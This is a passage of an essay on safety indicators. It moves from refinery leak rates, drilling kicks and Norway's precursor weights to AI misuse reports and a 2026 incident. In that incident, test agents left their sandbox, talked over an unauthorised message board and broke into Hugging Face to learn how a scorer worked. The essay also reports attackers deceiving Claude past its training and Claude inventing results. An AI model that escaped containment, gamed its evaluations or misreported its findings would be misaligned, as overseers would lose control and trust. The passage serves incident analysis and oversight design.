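| 100 | 200 | About 1 in 250 million |

With 300 events, the expected number in the second year is 150 and the standard deviation is about 8.7, so 200 is almost six standard deviations above the mean. The rise in leaks at Texas City between 2002 and 2004 would be even less likely by chance. The middle row still calls for some caution, because a company that sees 30 events over two years at each of 20 sites should expect about one site to show such a doubling even if nothing has changed.

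These figures depend heavily on exposure being equal in both years. If exposure doubles in the second year, each event has a two-in-three chance of falling in that year. At least two of three events then fall in that year about 74% of the time, and a rise from 100 to 200 is what an unchanged rate per unit of exposure would produce. This matters more for AI developers than for refineries, because the use of a model can double within a year. The figures also depend on the events being independent. If one group of hackers is behind 100 of the recorded incidents, those incidents are closer to one event than to a hundred.

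The same arithmetic explains Hopkins's zoom effect between an industry and a single site. Suppose each of 100 refineries has a serious release once every ten years on average. The industry will have about 10 a year, or about 20 if the rate doubles, and people would probably notice the increase. A single refinery will have no serious release in about 90% of years at the original rate and about 82% at the doubled rate, so its manager could watch for a decade and still not know which rate applied.

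RP 754's formula doesn't remove this problem. A refinery with 2,600 full-time workers logs about 5.2 million hours a year. One Tier 1 event gives it a rate of 0.038, and a second doubles the rate to 0.077.

API's annual report combines the results of U.S. refineries, which provides enough events to track the industry as a whole. Managers of a single site need either the more frequent events in Tier 3 or HSE's rule of investigating every failure, which doesn't require a rate.

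### Whether the lower tiers predict the top one

The lower tiers give a company more events to count, but counting them helps only if they are connected to the disasters in the top tier. CCPS calls Tier 2 events a leading indicator for Tier 1 and expects near-miss data to help predict more serious incidents. Its argument is causal rather than statistical, since a small leak and a large one can result from the same weak safeguard, and a company that repairs the safeguard after the small leak may prevent the large one. This is plausible for many leaks, but it doesn't establish that a refinery with more Tier 3 events is more likely to have a Tier 1 event.

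A study of this question would compare the Tier 3 and 4 records of sites that later had Tier 1 events with those of similar sites that didn't. Such a study would be difficult under RP 754 because Tier 1 events are so rare that researchers would have to pool many sites, and CCPS considers Tiers 3 and 4 too specific to each facility to compare across sites. One refinery might count every opening of a relief valve, while another counts only failed inspections. Successful prevention would also hide the connection, because a site that responds well to its near misses may have many of them and no disasters.

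It is also unclear whether a rise in reported near misses is good or bad. CCPS treats a rise as a warning sign, but considers it a good sign soon after a company starts a reporting programme, because staff have become more aware of hazards. Both can be true, because better reporting means that a larger share of near misses is recorded. But a manager who can explain any rise as better reporting and any fall as better safety will never treat a change in the indicator as a warning. A company could reduce this problem by counting events that instruments record automatically, such as a relief valve opening, separately from those that depend on someone filing a report.

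The wider claim that frequent small events predict rare large ones goes back to Heinrich's triangle, a much older and disputed model of workplace accidents, and RP 754's tiers don't settle that dispute.

### Why the Board accepted the standard

In March 2007, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked for a standard with leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting, and others for individual plants. It also wanted a wide range of people to help write the standard, including representatives of labour, government, environmental organisations and science.

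More than 15 years later, in October 2022, the Board closed the recommendation to API as an "Acceptable Alternative Action". According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), RP 754's third edition contained the indicators the Board had asked for and methods for using them. The drafting committee had also met the American National Standards Institute's rules on openness, balance, consensus and due process. But the committee included no community leaders, regulators, or representatives of environmental groups or scientific disciplines, and nobody from other industries with experience of such indicators. API had invited a broad range of participants, and the Board noted that membership was voluntary.

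The Board's decision was reasonable because a working standard existed and API could not force anyone to join the committee. But the groups missing from the committee included many of the people who would rely on the public figures, and the standard written without them keeps Tier 3 and 4 indicators internal.

The Board also gave RP 754 too much credit in finding that it offers leading indicators for public reporting. The tiers meant for the public, 1 and 2, count releases that have already happened, so both are lagging by HSE's formal definition. Tier 2 is leading only in CCPS's sense that a smaller release may come before a larger one. From these tiers, the public can learn how many releases a company has had, but not how many of its alarms failed their last test.

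Both public tiers also start with a release of material. This suits refineries, where a leak is usually the first step towards a fire or explosion. On a drilling rig, a kick, which is an unplanned flow of fluid into the well, is an important warning, but a crew can control it without releasing anything.

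## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: a release count that missed blowout risk

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. A blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil, gas or other fluid from a well. The gas ignited and killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled the well. By then BP had spent several years correcting the mistake it made at Texas City, and it was tracking leaks across the whole company. Leak counts were a sensible way to monitor a refinery but nearly useless for judging the risk of a blowout.

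### Why leaks were the wrong count for drilling

BP had taken the Baker panel's advice and made losses of containment its central process safety indicator. *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling*, Hopkins's 2011 working paper for the Chemical Safety Board's inquiry, describes how analysts at headquarters presented the figures uniformly so that managers could compare different parts of the company. In 2010 BP adopted the definitions in RP 754 and concentrated on Tiers 1 and 2, the larger releases.

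Many of the releases on a drilling rig have nothing to do with blowouts, so a rig could reduce its releases without becoming any safer from one. Drilling through some rocks, especially shale, frees gas, which the crew normally vents into the air. The Deepwater Horizon had so much of this gas that one witness said he had become "somewhat immune" to the alarms. He began to pay attention when the reading reached 200, the level at which the crew had to stop welding and grinding. The rig did not report this gas as a loss of containment, and Hopkins argues that reporting it would not have helped, because routine gas does not indicate that a well is about to flow.

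The gas was still a fire hazard, and Hopkins wanted an indicator for it. RP 754 classifies releases by weight, which nobody can realistically estimate for vented gas, so he suggested counting the times gas reached a dangerous concentration.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because gas that mixes into the drilling fluid makes it lighter, which can help start a blowout. But a count of gas releases is a poor substitute for measuring the fluid's weight.

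BP also told the National Academy of Engineering that "oil spill data is a process safety metric". Most of these spills came from hydraulic hoses, and a rig has thousands of them. The crew recorded a leak if fluid from a burst hose stayed on deck, and a spill if it reached the sea. That distinction is useful for controlling pollution but irrelevant to blowout risk, because a burst hose on deck doesn't affect the pressure at the bottom of the well.

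### Kicks and cement failures

While drilling, a crew keeps the well full of a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the surrounding rock. If the mud's pressure falls below the pressure in the rock, fluid flows into the well. This unplanned flow is called a kick. The crew can usually stop it by closing the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well, and pumping in heavier mud. If they don't notice the kick, gas rises through the well and expands, pushing out the mud above it. This lowers the pressure further and lets in more gas.

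A kick is a precursor in the strict sense. A blowout happens when a crew fails to control a kick, so a company that had no kicks would have no blowouts.

Kicks are also more common than blowouts. A study for the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the US offshore regulator, found 39 blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico between 1992 and 2006, or 2.6 a year. Hopkins considers this too few to be useful, since at that rate about one year in eight would have five or more by chance.

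Hopkins recommends counting kicks per year for each company and for the whole Gulf. Critics object that difficult wells kick more often. Hopkins agrees, and suggests adjusting the counts with an index that sorts wells into five levels of complexity, based on water depth, well depth, the number of steel linings and the amount of salt in the drill's path. An AI developer would face a similar problem in comparing an hour an agent spends working on a spreadsheet with an hour it spends attacking a test network.

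Failed cement jobs are another precursor. Crews pump cement around the steel lining of a well to seal it off from the rock, and if the seal fails, oil and gas can get in. Cement failures started 18 of the 39 blowouts. A cement failure also started the Macondo blowout, after two earlier ones higher up the same well.

Those figures are a reason to track cement failures, but to judge how dangerous a single failure is, a regulator would also need to know how many cement jobs failed without causing a blowout. Eliminating every cement failure would have prevented at most 46% of the blowouts, and a count of cement failures would have given no warning of the other 21.

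### How long a crew takes to notice

On the night of the accident, the crew took about 40 minutes to recognise the kick, and by then it was too late. A little over a month earlier, the same rig had another kick that went unnoticed for 33 minutes. Later analysis indicated that the crew should have recognised it much sooner.

Hopkins proposes response time as a separate indicator from the number of kicks because the two measure different safeguards. The number of kicks shows how often the mud or cement fails to hold back the fluid, while response time shows whether the crew can catch the failure. Instruments on the rig record the data automatically, so the indicator does not depend on anyone filing a report.

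Real kicks are too rare on one rig to show a trend in response times. But BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, also simulated kicks in unannounced drills, perhaps once a week, and timed the crew's response. Weekly drills would produce about 50 measurements a year. In Hopkins's earlier terms, a slow response in a drill is a type B failure, found in testing, and a slow response to a real kick is type C.

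Hopkins gives no results from the drills, so it isn't clear whether the crews did badly and nobody acted, or did well and then missed a real kick. The second is quite possible, because a crew that watches closely for kicks while drilling may be less alert once it believes that cement has sealed the well. Drills are most informative when they include the conditions in which people least expect trouble.

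The 33-minute delay was alarming even as a single event. A rule requiring work to stop after any kick that went unnoticed for, say, 15 minutes would have applied a month before the blowout. It might have prevented the accident, depending on what an investigation would have found and how BP and Transocean would have responded.

Coal mines in Queensland, Australia, already had rules of this kind. Three disasters near the town of Moura killed 36 miners between 1975 and 1994, and the state then required "trigger action response plans" for every hazard that could kill several people. Wilkinson's *Progress on Process Safety Indicators*, another discussion paper for the Board, describes how they work. The mine first defines normal conditions for each hazard. It then sets several trigger levels of increasing seriousness and states what workers must do at each one, up to withdrawing everyone from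 the mine.

Wilkinson, a former British safety regulator, suggested a trial of such plans in drilling, with triggers based on known causes of kicks, such as mud that is too light. He thought the plans would make it harder for a group to explain away bad news, as the Macondo crew seemed to him to have done when they tested the cement. An AI developer could apply this design by timing how long its staff take to notice an agent outside its permitted environment, staging such breaches for practice, and deciding in advance how long a delay requires a pause.

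### What operators had to report

Norway and Australia both required operators to report all kicks and all releases of oil and gas. Australia's regulator also calculated gas releases per unit of production. The United States required reports of blowouts, fires, explosions and damage to safety equipment, but not of kicks, the most direct precursor of blowouts. It required reports of gas releases only if they caused equipment to shut down or involved poisonous hydrogen sulphide.

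Hopkins recommended that the regulator require operators to report kicks, response times, cement failures and gas alarms, but the main reporting rule seems to have changed little. MMS required operators to report "all losses of well control", and its successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), kept that requirement. Under the rules published by BSEE (2014), an operator must report such a loss orally at once and in writing within 15 days. The definition covers uncontrolled flows and flows that the crew sends through a diverter, a pipe that carries gas away from the rig. It does not cover a kick that the crew stops by closing the blowout preventer. Operators still had to report the flows in this definition in January 2025, according to FindLaw, and the definition was still in the regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes them.

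BP changed its own practice sooner. By May 2011 it had a new list of drilling indicators. The first was roughly the number of kicks, and others included overdue repairs to safety equipment and the number of times managers had allowed engineers to depart from technical rules. BP said it was "tracking" these figures, but Hopkins could not tell how it planned to make them matter, for instance by including them in managers' performance agreements.

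### Norway's risk-level project

Norway uses kicks in a national measure of risk. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, traces the project to a dispute in the late 1990s. Unions and regulators feared that offshore work was becoming as dangerous as it had been in the 1970s, while company managers claimed that safety "had never been better". The government started the project to settle the facts, and according to Vinnem both sides quickly accepted its first report, in 2001. He helped develop the method and edited the reports for a decade, so he is well informed but not a neutral judge of the project's success.

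Counting disasters would not have settled the argument, because there were too few. The project instead counts precursors of several kinds, including kicks, larger gas leaks, ships on a collision course and structural damage. It gives each incident a weight equal to the number of deaths that such an incident would cause on average:

risk indicator = sum of (incidents of each type × expected deaths per incident) ÷ hours worked

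The weight for a well incident is the chance that it becomes a blowout multiplied by the average number of deaths in a blowout. The regulator, Havtil, puts that average at 0.75 on a fixed platform and 0.30 on a mobile rig. The values below come from its method report, *Metoderapport Utviklingstrekk 2025 Norsk Sokkel*. Shallow gas is gas that the drill hits close to the seabed.

| Type of well incident | Chance of a blowout | Expected deaths, fixed platform | Expected deaths, mobile rig |
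|---|---|---|---|
| Regular ("green") | 0.2% | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |
| Serious ("yellow") | 1% | 0.0075 | 0.0030 |
| Shallow gas, serious ("yellow") | 5% | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| Shallow gas, critical ("red") | 75% | 0.56 | 0.22 |

The regulator assesses other critical incidents individually. The colours follow an industry guideline that ranks incidents by which barriers failed and how badly. The guideline is now in its seventh revision, Offshore Norge's *Recommended guidelines for Classification and categorization of well control incidents* (2026). When the regulator adopted this classification in 2013, it reassessed all the earlier incidents, so the trend remained comparable before and after the change.

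As in RP 754, the weights keep minor events from dominating the total. Fourteen regular incidents on mobile rigs add 0.0084 expected deaths, and one critical shallow gas incident adds about 26 times as much. But a few serious incidents now make the total jump from year to year, so the regulator relies on a three-year average.

The weights are also rough. The regulator's drilling specialists estimated the chances of a blowout from their own judgement and the incident record. The figure of 0.30 deaths is the average of five risk analyses whose results ranged from 0.12 to 0.73. An average also doesn't show how severe the worst outcomes are, since most blowouts may kill nobody while one kills 11.

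The number of precursors fell from around 100 a year in the early 2000s to fewer than 40 by 2013, and has been roughly flat since. Vinnem notes that progress stopped around when oil prices collapsed, though nobody has established that one caused the other. Havtil (2026) recorded 32 precursors in 2025, the same number as in 2024. Fifteen were well control incidents, fourteen green and one red. In the red incident, water mixed with gas gushed up through the drill floor, and the gas spread rapidly to several parts of the rig.

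Fifteen incidents in a whole country are too few to divide among companies. Vinnem says the same of all the precursors combined, so the project doesn't publish its overall indicator for each operator. Hopkins's count of kicks per company may therefore work only for large companies or in regions with more drilling. Smaller operators would have to count the causes of kicks instead, such as light mud or poor cement.

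The project also collects leading indicators, and in 2025 some of them looked worse than the incident count. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in a year. On average, the emergency shutdown valves on risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, failed their tests more often than the industry's standard allows.

It is hard to say how well the overall indicator predicts disasters, because researchers have no recent ones to check it against. By the project's definition, no major accident has occurred on a Norwegian platform or rig since 1990. Havtil itself cautions that an indicator based on past incidents does not give a full picture of future risk.

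### Justifying an indicator for a new hazard

BP had good reason to trust its count of leaks at refineries, where leaks lead to fires, but it wrongly assumed that the count would work equally well for drilling. To justify an indicator for a new hazard, a company has to describe the steps by which the event it counts could lead to the catastrophe, and then ask whether fewer such events would make the catastrophe less likely. By this test, kicks are a valid indicator of blowout risk, but burst hoses are not.

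Kicks would not be a useful indicator for other kinds of offshore disaster. Wilkinson gives two examples. The Alexander Kielland, an accommodation rig, was lost in 1980 after a structural failure, and 123 people died. The Ocean Ranger sank in 1982 after problems with its ballast, and 84 died. Neither accident began with a kick or involved a loss of containment. Norway's project covers such accidents only because it counts structural damage separately.

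Where records exist, a company can also estimate how many past catastrophes began with a given event, and how often that event leads to one. In the Gulf, 18 of 39 blowouts began with cement failures, but it is unknown how often a cement failure leads to a blowout. In Norway, the regulator estimates that one in 500 regular well incidents leads to a catastrophe.

AI developers have no comparable records for the catastrophes that worry them most, so they have to rely more on describing the steps that would lead to one. The number of accounts a developer removes for fraud, for example, does not indicate how likely its own agents are to commit sabotage, because a user's fraud does not bring an agent closer to escaping its sandbox. Misuse reports can help by showing which steps of a real attack a model carried out, as Anthropic's 2025 account of an espionage campaign did.

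## The 2025 AI espionage takedown: what a misuse report shows about capability

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. The company named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the best-known example of a threat-intelligence report, in which a developer describes misuse it has found and the accounts it has removed. Such a report provides evidence from real use, but the company whose model was misused writes it from logs that nobody else can see.

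### What Anthropic reported

The human operators chose roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means four or five, the group got into about 15% of its targets. This figure isn't a success rate for the model, because the report doesn't show how well each target was defended or how many attacks Anthropic's bans cut short.

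Claude's training should have made it refuse the work, but the operators deceived it about who they were and what the work was for. Their sustained activity eventually gave them away. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long Anthropic took to notice it. That delay is the equivalent of the response time that Hopkins wanted drilling companies to record for kicks.

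The most quoted figure is that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic estimated this from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but didn't define the unit of work, which greatly affects how large people's share appears. In one of the company's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times in each example are paired, and likewise the longest, people contributed about 3 to 5% of the hours. But people decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen logins to go further into a network, and what data to take. Their share of the important decisions was far higher than 10 to 20%.

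Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as logins that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Investigators face the same problem, because a break-in that Claude reports in a log may not have happened.

### What follows about capability

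The case sets a lower bound on Claude's ability, because it shows that Claude could do most of the work in a real intrusion against a defended organisation when people approved the main steps. A failed campaign would not have set an upper bound, since the operators might have been unlucky or clumsy.

It is harder to say how much Claude added. GTG-1002 was well funded and professionally coordinated, and could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without it. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools and wrote code mainly to connect them. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now "potentially" run attacks on this scale, but this was a prediction, because the group it had caught was experienced.

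The prediction has held up fairly well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One campaign came from a single politically motivated hacker, and two members of another group were undergraduates. This is one company's reading of cases it selected, but it suggests that the campaign taken down in 2025 was an early example of a wider pattern.

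In the newer report, Anthropic also looked at speed, scale and depth to try to judge "uplift", the difference between the harm done with AI and the harm that would have been done without it. Nobody observed the same attackers working without the model, so the result is an investigator's judgement.

### The missing technical evidence

Security researchers objected to the 2025 report almost at once. One practitioner, quoted by The Stack, called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The main complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that let other defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, also said the methods were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections".

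Others doubted the account itself, with some calling it "made up" or overstated, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* both reported particular scepticism about the autonomy figure.

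Jacob Klein of Anthropic replied, through CyberScoop, that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to make them public. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, shared some of the concern about transparency but credited the company for disclosing the attacks.

Klein's reply answers the practical part of the complaint, because at least some defenders could act on the case, but it doesn't help readers check the 80 to 90% figure. Indicators of compromise could confirm that an intrusion happened, but only the session logs show how the work was divided between people and the model. An outside auditor with access to those logs could test the figure without publishing anything useful to attackers.

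Beaumont's point about familiar methods is less damaging than it sounds, because Anthropic had said much the same about the tools. The two sides disagree about what should count as a new capability. GTG-1002 is strong evidence if a threshold concerns carrying out known attacks faster and against more targets, but weak evidence if it concerns inventing new ones.

By September 2026, Anthropic was publishing network addresses and domain names for several of its cases, but complaints continued. The National (2026) quoted an X user who wrote that the company's claims "cannot be verified".

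### From detection to publication

Investigations begin in several ways. The GTG-1002 investigation began with the pattern of use. In a case from May 2026, Anthropic looked further after one of its classifiers, a program that screens requests, blocked one about a virus. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian fraud ring that started with an outside lead from WhatsApp.

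Investigators then try to work out which accounts belong together, who controls them and whom they have harmed. For GTG-1002 this took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

Many operators have a model write up their work, so their own words can be informative, but they can also mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had removed accounts linked to a Russian influence campaign, whose members had used ChatGPT mainly to report to their superiors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they had also asked ChatGPT to find events they had no part in but could claim credit for. OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed.

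Banning an account doesn't necessarily stop the person behind it. One research-platform operator whom Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days. The number of banned accounts is also a poor guide to the number of offenders. Anthropic attributed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to a single company, Alibaba, which it accused of copying Claude's abilities. In another case, one account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Counting accounts would make the Alibaba case look thousands of times larger than the reseller case, although the reseller case involved more separate users.

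Finally, Anthropic chooses which cases to publish. It says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. This selection is sensible if the aim is to warn other defenders, but it means the report can't show how common any kind of misuse is. Most of the hacking operations it describes used AI to carry out or direct the attack, but such operations may be a tiny minority of all misuse.

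Publication also adds delay. The September report covers activity that Anthropic stopped as early as December 2025. A developer can avoid this delay by basing its own trigger on internal records, which it can use on the day of detection, but a regulator that relies on published reports may be nine months behind.

### Three companies' newest reports

OpenAI's October report shows that the harm an operation does may be weak evidence of what the model can do. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five on a scale of impact, the second-highest level and the highest it had given any operation it had disrupted, because politicians in several countries had apparently responded to it publicly. Yet AI-generated material made up only a minority of the campaign's work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The local staff of a fake research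 institute did much of the rest without knowing whom they worked for. A trigger based on impact would have gone off here, but the developer would have learned almost nothing about whether its model had become more dangerous.

OpenAI has sometimes drawn conclusions about capability from its cases. In an October 2025 update, OpenAI (2025) wrote that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster" and not gaining novel offensive capability from its models. A month later, Anthropic announced a "fundamental shift". The two statements are compatible because GTG-1002 mainly gained speed. The companies were also watching different users, though OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers often move between models.

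Google has a wider view than either because its threat-intelligence group draws on its own defences and on investigations at victims' premises by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. It can therefore learn of attacks that used another company's model. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, Google had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. Full autonomy is a stricter standard than the one Anthropic applied to GTG-1002, whose operators approved each major step.

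The next edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out ten weeks later, on 16 November. It described a system that found and exploited software flaws with no human involvement, the first Google had identified, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Investigators found the system on an exposed server, alongside data stolen from victims. However, Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quoted Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, but faster and at greater scale.

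All three companies publish numbers, but the numbers measure different things.

| Company and date | Counts | What is missing for a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Accounts, targets or messages in individual cases; about 35 research efforts found in one 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions | The amount of activity the sweep covered, and the share of such efforts it would catch |
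| OpenAI, October 2026, as reported by CNA | Nearly 100 articles that an Iranian campaign placed in about a dozen outlets; an impact rating for the Russian one | The number of accounts, which OpenAI did not disclose |
| Google, November 2026, as reported by NTN24 | Zero-day flaws, which attackers can exploit before a fix exists: an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, then 22 in August | How many of the flaws involved AI |

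OpenAI has also given a running total, of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025.

None of these figures is a rate of misuse per user or per session. Anthropic's sweep comes closest because the company fixed the period and the group of users, then counted the efforts it found, harmless or not. Most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science. If Anthropic repeated the sweep every quarter with the same method and published the volume of activity searched, it would have a usable trend.

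### Whether a takedown has changed a threshold decision

Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 says the company responded by banning the accounts, improving its classifiers for cyber misuse, starting work on earlier detection and using the case to inform its policies on cyber harm. The account doesn't mention reassessing whether Claude had crossed a capability threshold. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a hacking case would be very unlikely to show that it had, because none of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks by users.

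The company's formal risk assessments seem to rest mainly on other evidence. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about sabotage by the model itself on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and tests before release. Experience with earlier models could include incidents, but the report uses it as background, not as a condition that decides the outcome. The findings quoted in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), from the same month, also came from evaluations, in which two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes.

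Biology shows the order of events most clearly. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its recent models because tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability. It presents its takedowns as evidence that people with worrying research programmes seek out its models and evade its controls. It explicitly says they are not evidence that Claude is making a biological attack imminent. The cases did persuade the company that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

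Takedowns have changed how these companies detect misuse and whom they want to serve, but there is no clear public example of one changing a finding about a threshold. One may have influenced a decision in private. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 came after an incident, but the company's own agents caused that incident, not its users.

### How far one takedown should move an estimate

A developer that wanted to use takedowns in threshold decisions would need to know how much weight to give them. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has crossed a cyber threshold. It also estimates a 20% chance of seeing a serious takedown within the quarter if the model has crossed, and a 5% chance if it hasn't. These figures are invented, but the same method works with others. For 1,000 models in this position, the expected results are:

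| | Serious takedown | No serious takedown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Threshold not crossed | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

If the developer sees a takedown, its model is one of the 95 in the first column, and 60 of those have crossed, so the estimate rises from 30% to about 63%. If it sees none, its model is one of 905, of which 240 have crossed, and the estimate falls only to about 27%.

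A takedown is four times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold, so seeing one raises the probability that it has by 33 points. Seeing none is likely either way, at 80% if the model has crossed and 95% if it hasn't, so it lowers that probability by only about 3.5 points. The changes balance on average because the chance of seeing a takedown is only 9.5%, against 90.5% for seeing none.

The result is sensitive to both probabilities.

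| Chance of a takedown if crossed | Chance if not crossed | Estimate after a takedown | Estimate after none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 63% | 27% |
| 20% | 15% | 36% | 29% |
| 80% | 5% | 87% | 8% |

The second row applies if skilled attackers can do a lot of damage with a model that is still below the threshold. GTG-1002 probably falls between the first two rows. The group was skilled, its tools were widely available and people approved the main steps, which makes it easier to imagine the same campaign with a weaker model. The speed of the work and the small amount of human effort make it harder to imagine.

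A developer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. When Anthropic announced the case, it noted that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. If the starting figure of 30% is based partly on those evaluations, the two probabilities must also be estimated with them in mind.

As the third row shows, a quarter with no detected misuse is reassuring only if the developer is confident that a dangerous model would soon lead to serious misuse and that its own monitoring would probably catch it. Further quiet quarters add less reassurance than they appear to, because a monitor that misses a certain kind of attack in March will probably miss it in June too. Four quiet quarters would lower the estimate from 30% to about 18% only if each were independent.

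An absence of reported misuse can also result from good safeguards. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. It credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the model's ability to do harmful cyber work, and the general public can't use Mythos. Attackers could also use cruder models instead, and at least one company trying to copy Claude's hacking skills gave up on Fable and switched to an older version. The lack of observed misuse is good evidence that the protections work, but little evidence of what the models could do without them, which is what a capability threshold is meant to measure.

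A trigger built on takedowns should therefore be used only to add precautions, never to remove them. A serious case can justify adding safeguards or ordering slower, more expensive tests, but a quarter without one doesn't justify dropping either. The trigger works only if the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI was late to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

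## The Hugging Face breach, 2026: incidents found late that still led to pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI found out on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. When OpenAI and other developers searched their old records, they found more cases, some of them months old. OpenAI stopped work several times because of this evidence, even though all of it came after the incidents.

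### How the breach unfolded

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect the models' full ability. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in a more restricted form. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

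According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents got onto the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, taking control of some of its live systems and copying private code and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent but didn't know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

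OpenAI discovered its part in the breach partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. That activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on 20 July the staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. If the agents had not also been active in OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to discover its role.

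### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble, which it lists in the technical report.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July |
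| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, which had then crashed | Staff took the server offline, closed the gaps they had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company "missed and failed to act on" these signs. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

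Like the Deepwater Horizon's 33-minute kick, the 27 June alert was serious enough to justify stopping work without waiting for a trend. A rule requiring staff to halt any run in which an agent gets beyond its permitted environment would have applied in both May and June. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to say how often such a rule would have interrupted its research unnecessarily. But stopping one test run is much less disruptive than pausing a company's training, so a developer can tolerate a fair number of false alarms.

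OpenAI halted the tests in July and fixed the flaws that the agents had used, but the halt failed. The agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out, and on 8 July they found another. A trigger therefore needs a condition for restarting as well as one for stopping. Here, a sensible condition for restarting would have been that someone could explain why the agents had attacked the server.

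### What the investigations established

OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

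The count depends heavily on the unit. The breach could be counted as one incident, 700 offending agents, or more than 17,000 recorded events, the number Hugging Face reconstructed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). For a trigger, counting one incident makes the most sense, because the agents shared tools and plans and their actions were far from independent.

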